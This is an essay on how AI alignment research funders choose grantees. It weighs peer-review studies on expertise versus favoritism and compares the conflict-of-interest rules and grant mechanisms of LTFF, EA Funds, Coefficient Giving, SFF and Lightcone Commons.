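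This study offers little evidence on whether to choose people over projects, though it is often cited in favor of doing so. Juries chose the prizewinners, like the Hughes investigators, on their record and promise, without judging a particular project. The groups differed mainly in that Hughes investigators then had more time and freedom, better feedback and a lot more money. Per dollar, they published no more than scientists on NIH grants. The Hughes jury may also have been good at spotting people who were about to do something remarkable. Azoulay and colleagues can't rule that out. Their best model of who gets appointed explains only 16% of the variation, as noted on the blog Nintil, so the jury evidently responded to a lot that the data don't capture.

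Hughes investigators were some of the most accomplished biologists in the country, but when they applied for NIH grants, the panels gave them worse scores than they gave the prizewinners, an average of 178 against 162 on a scale where 100 is best. If the panels disliked their more adventurous plans, as defenders of reputation-based funding would predict, then Hughes funding may have protected work that project reviewers would refuse. Azoulay and colleagues also consider it possible that people with Hughes money didn't try very hard on their NIH applications.

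Alignment funders who choose people by reputation have not necessarily copied the part of the Hughes program that the study credits. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was under $40,000, and John Wentworth's second grant covered six months. A researcher who has to impress the same funder again in six months isn't very free to fail, however the funder chose them. Evan Hubinger's idea of giving proven researchers "a sort of tenure" is closer to the Hughes model. A funder that relies on project review could also offer longer grants without changing how it selects researchers.

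Freedom may matter most for researchers without much standing. In *Funding model and creativity in science*, Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018) compared competitive project grants with block funding, which a university gives its own researchers without an outside competition. Competitive grants were associated with more novel work among senior and male scientists, but with less among junior and female scientists. Wang and colleagues conclude that competitive selection is less receptive to novel ideas from low-status researchers. This is a correlation, and researchers may seek different kinds of funding for different kinds of project. But it suggests that project reviewers can tolerate unusual ideas from people with standing. If so, unconventional outsiders need protection most, and reputation-based funding doesn't protect them either.

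### How Li separated knowledge from favoritism

The economist Danielle Li measured what a funder gains and loses when evaluators already know an applicant's work. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers are better informed about projects in their own area but also more biased toward them, and that the gains "weakly dominate" the losses. The detailed figures here come from an earlier draft, Li (2013), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*.

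An NIH panel has about 30 scientists, who discuss the stronger applications and then vote. The final score is the average of their votes, and the NIH funds applications almost strictly in order of score. Li collected 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited that applicant's work in the previous five years. This measure mostly leaves out friends and close colleagues, because the NIH keeps co-authors, advisers and people from the same institution out of the decision. The remaining ties are close to known reasoning, since the reviewer has read the applicant's work and found a use for it.

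Reviewers tend to cite good scientists, so simply comparing applicants they cite with applicants they don't would not separate the effect of closeness from that of quality. To separate them, Li compared applicants cited by permanent panel members with applicants cited by temporary ones. Permanent members serve four-year terms and write the first assessment of eight to ten applications per meeting. Temporary members write one or two and often miss the votes on other applications. The two kinds of member have similar scientific records, and many people serve as both at different times. If two applicants at the same meeting are each cited by exactly one reviewer, one permanent and the other temporary, the applicants should be about equally good, but the one cited by the permanent member has a more influential reader.

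Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. These NIH grants require so much preliminary work that applicants have often nearly finished the research they propose. Li looked for papers that the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted how often other scientists later cited them. Funded and unfunded applications with the same score had about the same citation counts, which suggests that the grant money wasn't inflating them.

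With quality in hand, Li could estimate an equation of roughly this form:

chance of a grant = a + b × quality + c × close + d × (close × quality)

Here "close" means that an influential reviewer has cited the applicant. If c is positive, panels favor such applicants whatever the quality of their application, which Li interprets as bias. If d is positive, panels respond more strongly to quality when they know the applicant's work, which is expertise. A panel could have both, and these panels did:

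| Difference between applications | Change in the chance of a grant |
|---|---|
| 100 more future citations, no permanent member close | +0.67 percentage points |
| 100 more future citations, a permanent member close | +1.09 percentage points |
| One more permanent member close, same quality | +0.49 percentage points |

Panels were about 60% more responsive to the quality of work they knew. Their favoritism helped an applicant as much as roughly 73 extra citations would have, or a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. The average applicant had a 21% chance of a grant.

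To see which effect mattered more, Li recalculated every decision as if no permanent member had been close to any applicant, while holding the number of grants at each meeting constant. The decision would have changed for about 2,500 applications. The number of grants to applicants with a close permanent reviewer would have fallen by 4.5%, and the funded research as a whole would have earned 2–3% fewer citations. This is a better test than comparing average success because it concerns marginal grants.

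So the NIH gained slightly by letting informed but biased reviewers take part, and the published article's "weakly" describes the gain fairly.

The estimate could overstate or understate bias. In the simple model, better information alone can favor insiders. Li adjusts for how selective each panel had to be and reports that this made no difference, but the adjustment is approximate, so some of the apparent bias could still be information. The estimate is at least as likely to understate bias, because if scientists cite well-known people partly because they are well known, their citations will make favoritism toward them look justified. The citation measure also provides little information, since in the published version at least three quarters of applications scored zero on it, whether or not they got a grant.

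Differences among panels were much larger than the effect of close reviewers. At the median panel, an application one standard deviation better was about 6% more likely to win a grant. At a panel in the top quarter the figure was 13% or more, and in the bottom quarter to third, better applications did worse. Li suggests that some of those panels may have had other goals, such as supporting new investigators. Even so, a funder worried about grant quality might learn more from its evaluators' track records than from their ties to applicants.

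Li doesn't treat the result as a defense of closed circles. In an interview with the American Economic Association for *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li said that students who see a "very clubby" field may decide not to enter it. The published estimate can't include that effect because it covers only people who applied. Li also told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that researchers who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their work and applications, much as outsiders do in Lundberg and Startz's model.

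Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, examined whether funders learn anything from reading a plan that they couldn't learn from the applicant's record. Across more than 130,000 funded NIH grants, better panel scores went with more citations even after adjusting for the applicant's publications, past grants and institution. A score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations. A funder that looked only at track records would have missed this information. But the reviewers knew who the applicants were, so their scores may reflect private knowledge of the person as well as the merits of the plan.

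### Colleagues, co-authors and schools of thought

A reviewer's personal ties to an applicant can influence a panel's scores even when that reviewer doesn't score the application. In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold published an analysis of 114 applications for fellowships from Sweden's Medical Research Council. Applicants with ties to a committee member got higher scores for competence than equally productive applicants without them, and women got lower scores than equally productive men. The council didn't let committee members score people they were tied to, so the advantage must have come from the other members' scores. When Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the analysis on applications from 2004, the penalty for women had gone, but applicants with ties still had an advantage of about 15% in their scores.

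Both Swedish studies adjust for publication records and treat the connected applicants' remaining advantage as favoritism. Unlike Li's study, they can't test whether the committee also judged connected applicants more accurately. Some of the advantage might come from good information about people whose ability didn't yet show in their publications, which is quite plausible for young researchers.

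In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) studied 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at PLOS ONE, a journal that asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is sound. They measured closeness by the number of co-authorship steps between reviewer and author. Each step closer went with a score about 0.11 points better on a four-point scale. The effect persisted even among people several steps apart, who have never worked together and have little to gain from each other, which counts against friendship as the explanation. The researchers think the main cause is that scientists in different parts of the network belong to different schools of thought and honestly disagree about what counts as sound work.

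This matters for alignment because its schools of thought disagree about what the problem is. A grantmaker with no friends among the applicants may still find only those from one part of the field convincing.

These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, in which the reviewers closest to a proposal's subject scored it lowest. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, found the same pattern in ordinary reviews of 725 biomedical applications that named the applicants, so anonymity isn't the whole explanation. Reviewers who rated their own expertise higher gave harsher scores, although the seniority of reviewer and applicant affected this.

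The most likely reason is that the studies measure different kinds of closeness. Boudreau and Gallo measured knowledge of a subject, which helps a reviewer find flaws. Li measured whether the reviewer had cited the applicant, and people mostly cite work they find useful. An interpretability researcher might therefore be hard on interpretability proposals in general but generous to the few people whose papers they rely on. If that is right, whether adding subject experts helps or hurts outsiders depends on whether those experts have read the outsiders' work.

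### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Critics predict that narrow winners of an early grant will pull ahead of narrow losers by more than their work can explain. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) tested nearly this prediction in the Netherlands in *The Matthew effect in science funding*. The national research council ranks recent PhDs for a grant of up to €250,000 and funds everyone above a cut-off. Applicants one or two places above the cut-off should be nearly identical to those one or two places below it, so the grant probably caused any later gap between them.

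| | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for the mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Later won it | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10–16 years later | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers. Their publications and citations were no better, so Bol and colleagues found no sign that the first grant had led to more successful research. They also found that many narrow losers stopped applying, though most were still in Dutch academia.

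Among those who applied for the mid-career grant, about 44% of the earlier winners got it, compared with 25% of the earlier losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%, so applying less often explains only about a third of the gap. The rest comes from winners succeeding more often once they applied, either because the earlier grant impressed panels or because it had given them time to write a better proposal.

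*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, by a team under Vincent Traag of Leiden University, is a much larger replication that found a smaller effect with a different cause. It used 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, 20% of winners and 18% of losers later got another grant, a difference that chance could fairly easily produce (p = 0.087). A statistical model of all the applicants gave firmer results. Five years on, 36% of average-quality winners had applied again, compared with 29% of similar losers. Reviewers scored earlier winners no higher, and if anything slightly lower. One of the paper's referees noted that the team could see only applications to the same funder, so it could not distinguish rejected applicants who went elsewhere from those who gave up.

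The Dutch and international results agree that rejection discourages people, but disagree about whether reviewers make it worse by overvaluing past grants. If reviewers do, a funder should hide past grants from them. If rejected applicants don't come back, the funder should tell the good ones how close they were, as Traag recommends in RoRI's *Largest study of its kind*, a summary from the institute behind the replication. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives no feedback, so a stranger who just missed a grant can't tell that they were close, whereas an insider can probably ask somebody.

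All these funders rely at least partly on panels and written proposals, so early luck lasts under fairly conventional review too. Evidence that it lasts in alignment wouldn't by itself show that funding on reputation is to blame. One would need to know whether the gap is larger in alignment than elsewhere.

### When a leading scientist dies

Outsiders may also stay away from a field without anyone rejecting them. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied small areas of biomedicine after the early deaths of 452 eminent researchers. Because such deaths are unrelated to the state of the field, they could compare each area with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive. Papers by the dead scientist's collaborators fell sharply. Papers by people who had never worked with the scientist increased by a little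 under 10%, and an unusually large share of these became highly cited. The newcomers also drew on different earlier research.

Few of the scientists who died had been editing journals or sitting on grant panels, so most had not been directly blocking outsiders. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. Fewer outsiders entered the field where the scientist's close collaborators still controlled journals and funding.

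This is some of the best evidence that a prominent circle can hold back good work by others. It also shows why grant records might miss the problem, since the outsiders hadn't applied for anything. But these areas had an established leader and a settled way of working, which much of alignment lacks, so a newcomer with a strange idea has fewer accepted views to overturn there.

### How far the results carry over to alignment

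In these studies, evaluators who know an applicant's work bring useful information along with modest favoritism. Whether the balance is the same in alignment depends first on the size of the field. The NIH can fill a panel of 30 with people who mostly don't know a given applicant, and the average applicant in Li's data had been cited by only two of them. The other 28 votes dilute whatever favoritism those two show. A regrantor decides alone, without that dilution, and a champion rule deliberately removes it. The NIH also excludes close colleagues, so Li's finding supports relying on evaluators who have read the applicant's work, but not on the applicant's friends.

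The second difference is in how to tell whether the funder chose well. Every study here measures success by publications, citations or later grants. In biomedicine, thousands of scientists who have no connection with the panel decide what to cite. In alignment, the people who cite a paper, comment on it or recommend its author often also advise the funders. If they share a mistaken view, an alignment version of Li's study would record their bias as expertise. The study would be more convincing if researchers from a rival school judged quality, though they would have biases of their own.

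Time may be the hardest problem. Hughes investigators needed four or five years to pull ahead, and Li could follow citations for up to 16 years. A funder who expects dangerously capable AI within three years can't wait that long and has less reason to fund early failures. It might reasonably prefer people whose ability it can already see, even knowing that this excludes some better researchers it isn't familiar with. But defenders of reputation-based funding most want it to protect unconventional thinkers in long research programs, and most of those programs would finish too late to help.

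## Conflict-of-interest rules at alignment funders

The NIH keeps an applicant's co-authors and colleagues out of its decisions, which it can do because it has plenty of other scientists to ask. A small alignment fund may have only one manager who understands a proposal, and that manager may well know the applicant. These funds' conflict-of-interest rules show how often they expect such conflicts and how much expertise they will give up to avoid favoritism.

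### The LTFF's draft of 2020

In February 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) asked for comments on a draft policy for personal conflicts of interest. Habryka (2020), in *Request for Feedback*, expected a significant fraction of the fund's grants to go to people or organizations that its managers already had a relationship with. He and the other managers therefore decided that few conflicts should require a manager to step aside, and that the fund would compensate by being very open about the rest.

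The draft had three levels. At the lowest, a manager tells the other managers about the conflict. At the next, the fund also publishes the conflict if the grant goes ahead. At the highest, the manager doesn't vote or the fund doesn't make the grant, and the fund generally keeps the reason private.

| Manager's tie to the applicant | What the draft asked for |
|---|---|
| Ordinary friendship | Nothing |
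| Close friendship, at roughly four hours a month together | Disclosure |
| A joint project with $10,000 at stake or 50 hours of work | Disclosure |
| Considering the applicant for another job or grant | Disclosure |
| Sharing a home | Public disclosure, unless the manager steps aside |
| A romance that ended more than a year ago | Public disclosure, unless the manager steps aside |
| A partner or very close friend who works for the applicant | Public disclosure, unless the manager steps aside |
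| Close family, or a romance within the past year | Recusal |

Habryka didn't specify whether disclosure of close friendships and collaborations had to be public. The draft was lenient about these ties, which are probably the most common in a small field. A manager who had spent hundreds of hours working with an applicant could still vote on the grant. Habryka was stricter about romantic relationships because they accounted for more than half of the conflicts he had seen lead to abuses of power, and vaguer policies hadn't addressed them.

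The Centre for Effective Altruism was also still drafting a separate policy on managers' own organizations. Managers couldn't propose a grant to a group that employed them, had employed them in the past year or had them on its board, and they could vote on such a grant only if they were arguing against it. If a manager's partner worked for the applicant, the Centre's draft required recusal, while the LTFF's required only disclosure.

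### What EA Funds adopted

EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, ended up with a policy that was nearly the reverse of Habryka's draft. In 2021, *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* mentioned that the people making the appointments had recused themselves from some decisions under EA Funds' conflict policy, which wasn't public. After a reader asked about the policy again, Jonas Vollmer, who then ran EA Funds, posted the internal beta version.

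Under that version, managers by default stay out of the discussion and the vote if they are close friends with the applicant, work closely with them, live with them or are romantically involved with them. They also give up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues can write freely. Colleagues may still ask them for facts or an opinion, as they would ask a referee. The rule is stricter, but donors have less chance to check whether managers follow it, because the fund doesn't have to publish any conflict and managers needn't tell the fund's chair what kind of relationship they have.

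The policy had an exception for scarce expertise. If recusal left nobody able to judge an application, the fund would try to pass it to another good grantmaker. Failing that, it would "prefer an evaluation with conflict of interest over none". Vollmer's example was an applicant in technical AI safety who shares a house with the only person who knows that research area. The fund would discuss the conflict carefully, perhaps consult the trustees, and might still make the grant.

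Vollmer's successor later confirmed that this was still the policy, and said that EA Funds often advised managers with a conflict to proceed as usual, or to join the discussion without voting. One LTFF manager, Linchuan Zhang, at first stepped aside for even small conflicts. Later, Zhang would always step aside for romantic partners, very likely for employers and housemates, and probably for close friends. So the fund's practice seems to have settled between Habryka's draft and Vollmer's default.

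### Legal review at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving has professional staff, so it can ask someone outside the grant decision to rule on a conflict. According to its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a public summary of its internal rules, every grant investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and updates it at least once a year. The list includes family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports the investigator financially.

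The legal team reviews each list and recommends what to do. The mildest remedy is to tell the other people who approve the grant about the conflict. A stronger one is to have an independent reviewer evaluate the grant, and the strongest is for the investigator to withdraw. The choice depends on how serious the conflict is, how biased the decision might be or look, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. As at EA Funds, scarce expertise can justify a weaker remedy, so a friend of the applicant is more likely to stay involved in a grant for an agenda that few people understand than in one for a popular agenda.

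The organization's rules have changed little since it was called Open Philanthropy. The earlier summary described a list of "material conflicts" for which investigators had to take certain steps, whereas the legal team now "recommends" measures. The wording may be all that changed, since the current summary still refers to required steps. The main addition discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, because a board member owes loyalty to the grantee. Staff can attend board meetings as observers instead.

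Neither summary has thresholds like the LTFF's four hours a month, and neither mentions telling the public about a conflict. Habryka wrote in 2020 that Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing most of its conflicts because doing so was costly. One commenter replied that this made its work much harder to trust, since any decision might be biased. The commenter accepted that secrecy made more sense there than at the LTFF, because Open Philanthropy mainly advised a few donors who could presumably ask for details. But applicants, the people favoritism would harm, can't ask for those details.

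### Stepping aside in the S-Process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) changes its evaluators every round. According to an evaluator in the 2021 round, they look through the list of applicants and declare their conflicts of interest, and the whole group votes on each conflict at its first meeting. An evaluator with a conflict may answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stays out of the discussion, and can't direct money to that applicant. After serving for the fourth time, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that SFF's core process hadn't changed since 2021, apart from a new preliminary stage.

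If SFF applied this rule in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares couldn't have given money to their own organization, MIRI. In that case, the $46,000 MIRI received from their panel must have come from the other four members. The rule would also have prevented Nell Watson and Mowshowitz from funding their own groups.

Recusal hurts an applicant less at SFF than on an ordinary committee, because another enthusiastic evaluator can supply the money. But an applicant whose only enthusiastic evaluator is a friend gets nothing. The recusal rule therefore matters most to unconventional researchers, whom the S-Process otherwise protects well.

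In its 2025 announcement, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) put no restrictions on evaluators talking to the donor, Jaan Tallinn, outside the process. An evaluator could in principle stay silent about a friend in meetings and still recommend that friend to him. Three of that year's twelve evaluators were also anonymous, so nobody outside SFF can check whether they had ties to grantees.

Lightcone Commons, the newer platform that uses the S-Process, leaves conflicts of interest more to its donors. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) set out no rule for evaluators' conflicts, and no participant can block a grant that another wants to make. Donors choose whose judgment to follow and, by default, can see every evaluator's priorities. This protects donors only if they know who an evaluator's friends are, and evaluators may use pseudonyms, although Habryka expects this to be uncommon.

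The platform did make an exception for one obvious conflict. The LTFF planned to distribute about $2 million through it, and Habryka was both an LTFF manager and the head of Lightcone, which runs the platform. Caleb Parikh explained in *Closing the LTFF* that Lightcone waived its fees on that money to avoid any appearance of a conflict. The waiver removed Lightcone's direct financial gain, but the money still helped an LTFF manager's new project get started.

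### The argument over recusal

Will Bradshaw, one of the first people to comment on the LTFF's draft rules, thought they were too lax. He wanted managers to step aside for close friends and current collaborators, and to disclose ordinary friendships. Habryka answered that usually only one or two managers knew enough about a project to judge it, and that they were also the most likely to have a conflict. He gave the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. He believed that Open Philanthropy's staff had worked on the projects that grew into the center, and doubted that they had stepped aside when Open Philanthropy funded it, though he was guessing because he didn't know Open Philanthropy's internal rules.

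Another commenter, Ben Pace, defended Habryka by quoting an essay in which Open Philanthropy said it did not "put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest". The organization had hired specialists partly for their connections, so they were sometimes friends with the best potential grantees. Hiring this way makes conflicts likely, but it doesn't follow that the specialists should vote on their friends' grants.

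Vollmer saw little downside to recusal, because a recused manager could still supply information and the others could still approve the grant. They would also have to examine it more closely, which Habryka said he wanted. Habryka replied that in practice, recused managers stop making the case for a grant and their colleagues have no time to reconstruct it. The fund could spend at most an hour of the full committee's time on each grant. Managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*.

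Who is right probably depends on what the recused manager knows. The manager can quickly tell colleagues that an applicant finished their last three projects, and the colleagues can check. The manager would find it much harder to explain in an hour why a strange theory is promising, if they came to believe it over two years of conversation. Recusal therefore loses far more information when the case for a grant rests on an unfamiliar idea than when it rests on the applicant's record.

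Habryka also worried that the others would take the recused manager's word, so their votes would look independent but mostly reflect trust in one person. A critic used the same scenario to argue against him, pointing out that a judge who steps aside takes no part in the debate. If managers with serious conflicts still decide the outcome, the policy has achieved nothing. The critic wanted the other managers to research the application themselves, partly to avoid favoring people already in the community. This would be the best solution for a fund with enough staff, but the LTFF had few.

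Habryka thought recusal would also create bad incentives. Applicants would lose out by getting to know a grantmaker, and grantmakers would have reason to avoid the projects they found most exciting. There is some evidence that conflicts lose applicants funding. ACX Grants, a program run by the blogger Scott Alexander, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists "complicated conflicts of interest" among the reasons the program couldn't fund some ideas it considered great, but doesn't report how many it turned down for that reason.

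Habryka preferred to let a manager with a weak conflict keep voting while the fund gathered more references, and then to disclose the conflict publicly so that donors could judge. A donor who disapproves can stop giving the next year, but the grantee will already have the money. Disclosure might expose a manager who funded a friend, but the fund planned to write no conflict statements about rejected applicants, so disclosure wouldn't expose a manager who rejected someone out of dislike. Habryka acknowledged that leaving out rejections left many decisions without accountability.

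Other commenters on *Request for Feedback* objected on privacy grounds, saying that publishing a grantee's past relationships could embarrass people and deter some from applying. One suggested letting applicants ask for a particular manager to step aside, which would keep the relationship private. That is a sensible addition to any policy, but an applicant whose friend is the only sympathetic manager would hurt their own chances by using it.

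Some commenters doubted that anyone could vote fairly on a grant to a housemate or a close friend. One reply was that successful chief executives work closely with their senior staff, befriend them and still fire them when necessary. But a company usually notices when a senior manager performs badly, because sales drop or projects fail. A grantmaker who funds a friend's theoretical research may never learn that the grant was a mistake.

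To get around the dispute, Hamish Hobbs suggested the Australian public service's approach, in which staff report any conflict to a senior manager, who decides what to do about it and keeps a record. Coefficient Giving's legal team does much the same. Habryka was wary of adding a supervisory board to the LTFF because the board's members would have even less time than the fund's managers and nobody would feel responsible. Danielle Li found that NIH reviewers' knowledge slightly outweighed their bias, but this doesn't settle the dispute because the NIH had already removed applicants' friends from the reviewers.

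### A friend on a panel of five

To see what each remedy does, suppose five managers score proposals out of ten, and the fund supports any proposal that averages at least 5.5. Only one manager, a close friend of the applicant, understands the applicant's research agenda. The other four can't tell good work on it from bad, so they give every proposal on it a 5.

The applicant might submit a strong proposal that deserves an 8 or a weak one that deserves a 4. The friend adds four points out of loyalty, but the maximum score is 10, so the strong proposal gets a 10 and the weak one gets an 8.

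| Remedy | Strong proposal | Weak proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, with scores unchanged | 6.0, funded | 5.6, funded |
| Recusal | 5.0, refused | 5.0, refused |
| The friend's score counts half | 5.6, funded | 5.3, refused |
| A neutral expert replaces the friend | 5.6, funded | 4.8, refused |

The panel funds both proposals under disclosure and neither under recusal, so each rule leads to one mistake. Disclosure works better if the friend's four colleagues react to it. If each lowers their score by just 0.2 points after learning of the friendship, the weak proposal falls to 5.4 and fails, while the strong one still passes with 5.8. Recusal works better if the friend can answer questions. If the answers persuade two of the remaining four to raise their scores by one point, the strong proposal passes. But the friend might also persuade them to do this for the weak one.

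Halving the friend's vote gives the right answer both times, though partly by luck. Any weight between about 0.45 and 0.8 would work in this example, but a real fund wouldn't know how much the friend was exaggerating. Habryka considered a rule of this kind and worried that it was too detailed to keep up to date.

A neutral expert works best, if the fund can find one. The strong proposal needs a score of at least 7.5 from this expert, so it would be rejected if the expert were just one point too harsh. Someone from a rival school might well be harsher than that, and someone from the applicant's own school may be another friend.

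Now suppose the agenda is a mainstream one that all five managers understand. The other four give the strong proposal an 8 and the weak one a 4, so the fund supports the strong proposal and refuses the weak one whether or not the friend votes. The choice between recusal and disclosure changes the outcome only for the unconventional applicant. A fund that adopts strict recusal to stop favoritism should expect to support less unconventional work, unless it also pays for outside experts.

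Under a champion rule, where a single score of 8 would be enough for a grant, the fund would again support both proposals if it required disclosure and neither if it required recusal. It would also depend even more on finding a neutral expert.

### Conflicts that don't involve a friend

Conflict-of-interest rules work best when a conflict concerns one applicant. An investment in an AI company may affect a grantmaker's view of dozens of applicants. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. He said in an interview that the couple owned shares in the company and that he was about as conflicted as he could be. Recusal from grants to Anthropic would accomplish little, since the company raises money from investors. The conflict matters more for grants to researchers whose work might help, embarrass or slow down AI companies, which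 could include much of an alignment portfolio.

Coefficient Giving's rules cover part of this problem. Investigators must list financial interests that overlap with their grants, and staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, though the trading ban doesn't by itself make anyone sell shares they already own. The policy applies to staff, and the policy summary contains no rule for donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, who has invested in Anthropic.

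More donors will soon have such a stake. Parikh writes that funders are working out how to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies, and Mowshowitz expected some of the new donors to be people who could sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Even a donor who plans to give everything away has more to give if the share price rises. This might make a donor reluctant to support researchers who want AI companies to stop or slow down, although a shareholder could also believe that the company needs strong critics. None of this shows that an investment has changed a grant. Donors could make the question easier to study by publishing their investments.

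SFF's rule stops evaluators from funding their own organizations, but it doesn't necessarily stop them from judging groups that compete with theirs for donors. Habryka's draft guidelines encouraged managers to disclose when an applicant's organization competed with their own, or when the applicant belonged to a group they had fought with. The S-Process offers some protection against rivalry because a hostile evaluator can't veto a grant, whereas a single very low score can sink a proposal on a committee that averages scores. A champion rule is therefore less vulnerable to grudges than averaging is, although it is still open to favors.

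No rule described here treats agreement with an applicant's agenda as a conflict. Such a rule would be hard to write, since it would leave the decision to people who don't believe in the agenda. But shared beliefs can bias a fund as much as friendship does. When Evan Hubinger relied on two MIRI researchers to vouch for John Wentworth, the main risk was that they all shared a mistaken view of the field, which disclosing their friendships wouldn't have revealed.

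A fund can reduce this risk only through its choice of evaluators. One commenter on the LTFF's draft recommended having more managers with few social ties to the San Francisco Bay Area. Habryka replied that he was already the only manager who lived there. Living elsewhere makes friendships with applicants less likely, but managers in different cities can still read the same forum and hold the same opinions. EA Funds chose its 2021 managers privately, by asking existing managers, trustees and advisers to nominate candidates. It believed that managers with large networks do substantially better, which may be true, but they will also have more conflicts to declare.

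### Whether evaluators follow the rules

There is very little evidence on whether people follow these rules, because they report their own relationships and most of the reports are private. LTFF managers used to note possible conflicts in the shared spreadsheet of applications for their colleagues to consider. EA Funds could warn or remove managers who broke its later policy, and in severe cases it could return the grant money, but Vollmer gave no example of it doing so. At Coefficient Giving, failing to disclose a conflict may count as a performance issue. But its legal team can review only the ties it knows about, and an investigator has to decide which friends are close enough to list.

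After each round, a funder could report, without naming anyone, how many conflicts evaluators declared, how many led to recusal, and how often applicants got a grant in each case. If applicants almost never got funded after their friend stepped aside, that would support Habryka's warning about lost expertise, but it would also fit a fund whose managers had been favoring weak proposals from friends. To tell these apart, the fund could send some of the refused proposals to an outside expert who didn't know the applicants.

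## Ways in for applicants without connections

Applicants whom nobody at a funder knows must first get someone to read their application. Conflict-of-interest rules don't help with this, because they cover applicants whom an evaluator already knows. Funders differ in whose applications they read, which matters most to outsiders, and in who then decides, which matters most to people with unconventional agendas. A program can therefore help one group and do little for the other.

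| Route | Who can get an application read | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Mostly people who first win a speculation grant | Evaluators who each direct a share of the money |
| Lightcone Commons | Anyone, though no evaluator has to read it | Donors, who can follow evaluators or choose for themselves |
| Alignment Project | Anyone, while a call is open | Staff, then expert reviewers and a board |
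| Transformative AI Fund | Anyone, at any time | Full-time fund staff |
| ACX Grants | Anyone, in occasional rounds | Scott Alexander's team, with volunteer experts |
| Manifund regranting | Anyone whose project a regrantor notices | One regrantor |
| FAR.AI's grants | Researchers whom a trusted expert nominates | FAR.AI |

### Speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives "speculators" budgets to make early grants on their own. An applicant who receives one of these grants is guaranteed a place in the main round. SFF lists a speculation grant for 82 of its 88 entries in 2025. The median was $40,000, and the total was about $7.7 million, or 22% of the money SFF expected to distribute.

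A speculation grant counts toward the amount the evaluators later recommend. If they recommend less, the applicant still gets the full speculation grant, which happened seven times in 2025. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute got $235,000 from speculators, though the evaluators recommended only $85,000. Speculators can therefore give a project much more than the evaluators would. This helps unconventional research, but an applicant without connections may not know who the speculators are.

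The six entries without a speculation grant probably got in because an evaluator added them to the round. All six received money from the Freedom Track's evaluators. In 2024 this route had mainly let in academics whom the Fairness Track's evaluators liked, but in 2025 only one of the six got any money from that track, and it got $5,000. At least two of the six, the Center on Long-Term Risk and a team at Rethink Priorities, came from established organizations. Whether this route helps outsiders seems to depend on who is evaluating that year.

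### How the S-Process divides the money

Once the evaluators have their list, each writes a "marginal value function" for every application they want to support, showing how much the next dollar would be worth to the project given what it already has. An algorithm then takes the evaluators in turn and allocates each one's money to whatever that evaluator values most at that point (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

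Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, each have $30,000 to direct and allocate it $10,000 at a time. Ana likes a theory project and a benchmark. Ben likes the benchmark and a training course, and thinks the theory is worthless. The table shows how much each values the next $10,000:

| Evaluator and project | Project has $0 | Has $10,000 | Has $20,000 | Has $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, theory | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
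| Ana, benchmark | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben, benchmark | 9 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Ben, course | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

1. Ana gives $10,000 to the theory, which she values at 10. Ben gives $10,000 to the benchmark, which he values at 9.
2. Ana gives to the theory again, since more money there is worth 8 to her and the benchmark is worth 6. Ben gives to the benchmark again (8 against 6 for the course).
3. More money for the theory is now worth only 3 to Ana, so she gives her last $10,000 to the benchmark, which is worth 5. The benchmark then has $30,000, and adding to it is worth only 2 to Ben, so he funds the course instead.

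The theory gets $20,000 from Ana, the benchmark gets $30,000 ($10,000 from Ana and $20,000 from Ben), and the course gets $10,000 from Ben. Ben couldn't stop Ana from funding the theory. Because she contributed to the benchmark, he could give his last $10,000 to the course instead of the benchmark.

The donor, Jaan Tallinn, can adjust the final amounts, and his trust in each evaluator affects how much money that evaluator directs. If Ana had only $10,000 to direct, all of it would go to the theory and none to the course. An unusual project therefore needs an evaluator who likes it and whom the donor trusts. The algorithm treats Ana's support the same way whether she admires the theorist's plan or is an old friend, though SFF's conflict rule should keep her from funding a friend.

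### Extra panels and matching pledges

In 2025 SFF had six evaluators on its Main Track and three each on the Fairness and Freedom tracks. Applicants could request either special track or both, but evaluators often funded applications meant for other tracks. Applications aimed at the Freedom track, alone or together with Fairness, received $11.8 million from all evaluators combined. The Freedom evaluators directed $14 million, so at least $2.2 million of that went to applications that weren't aimed at their track.

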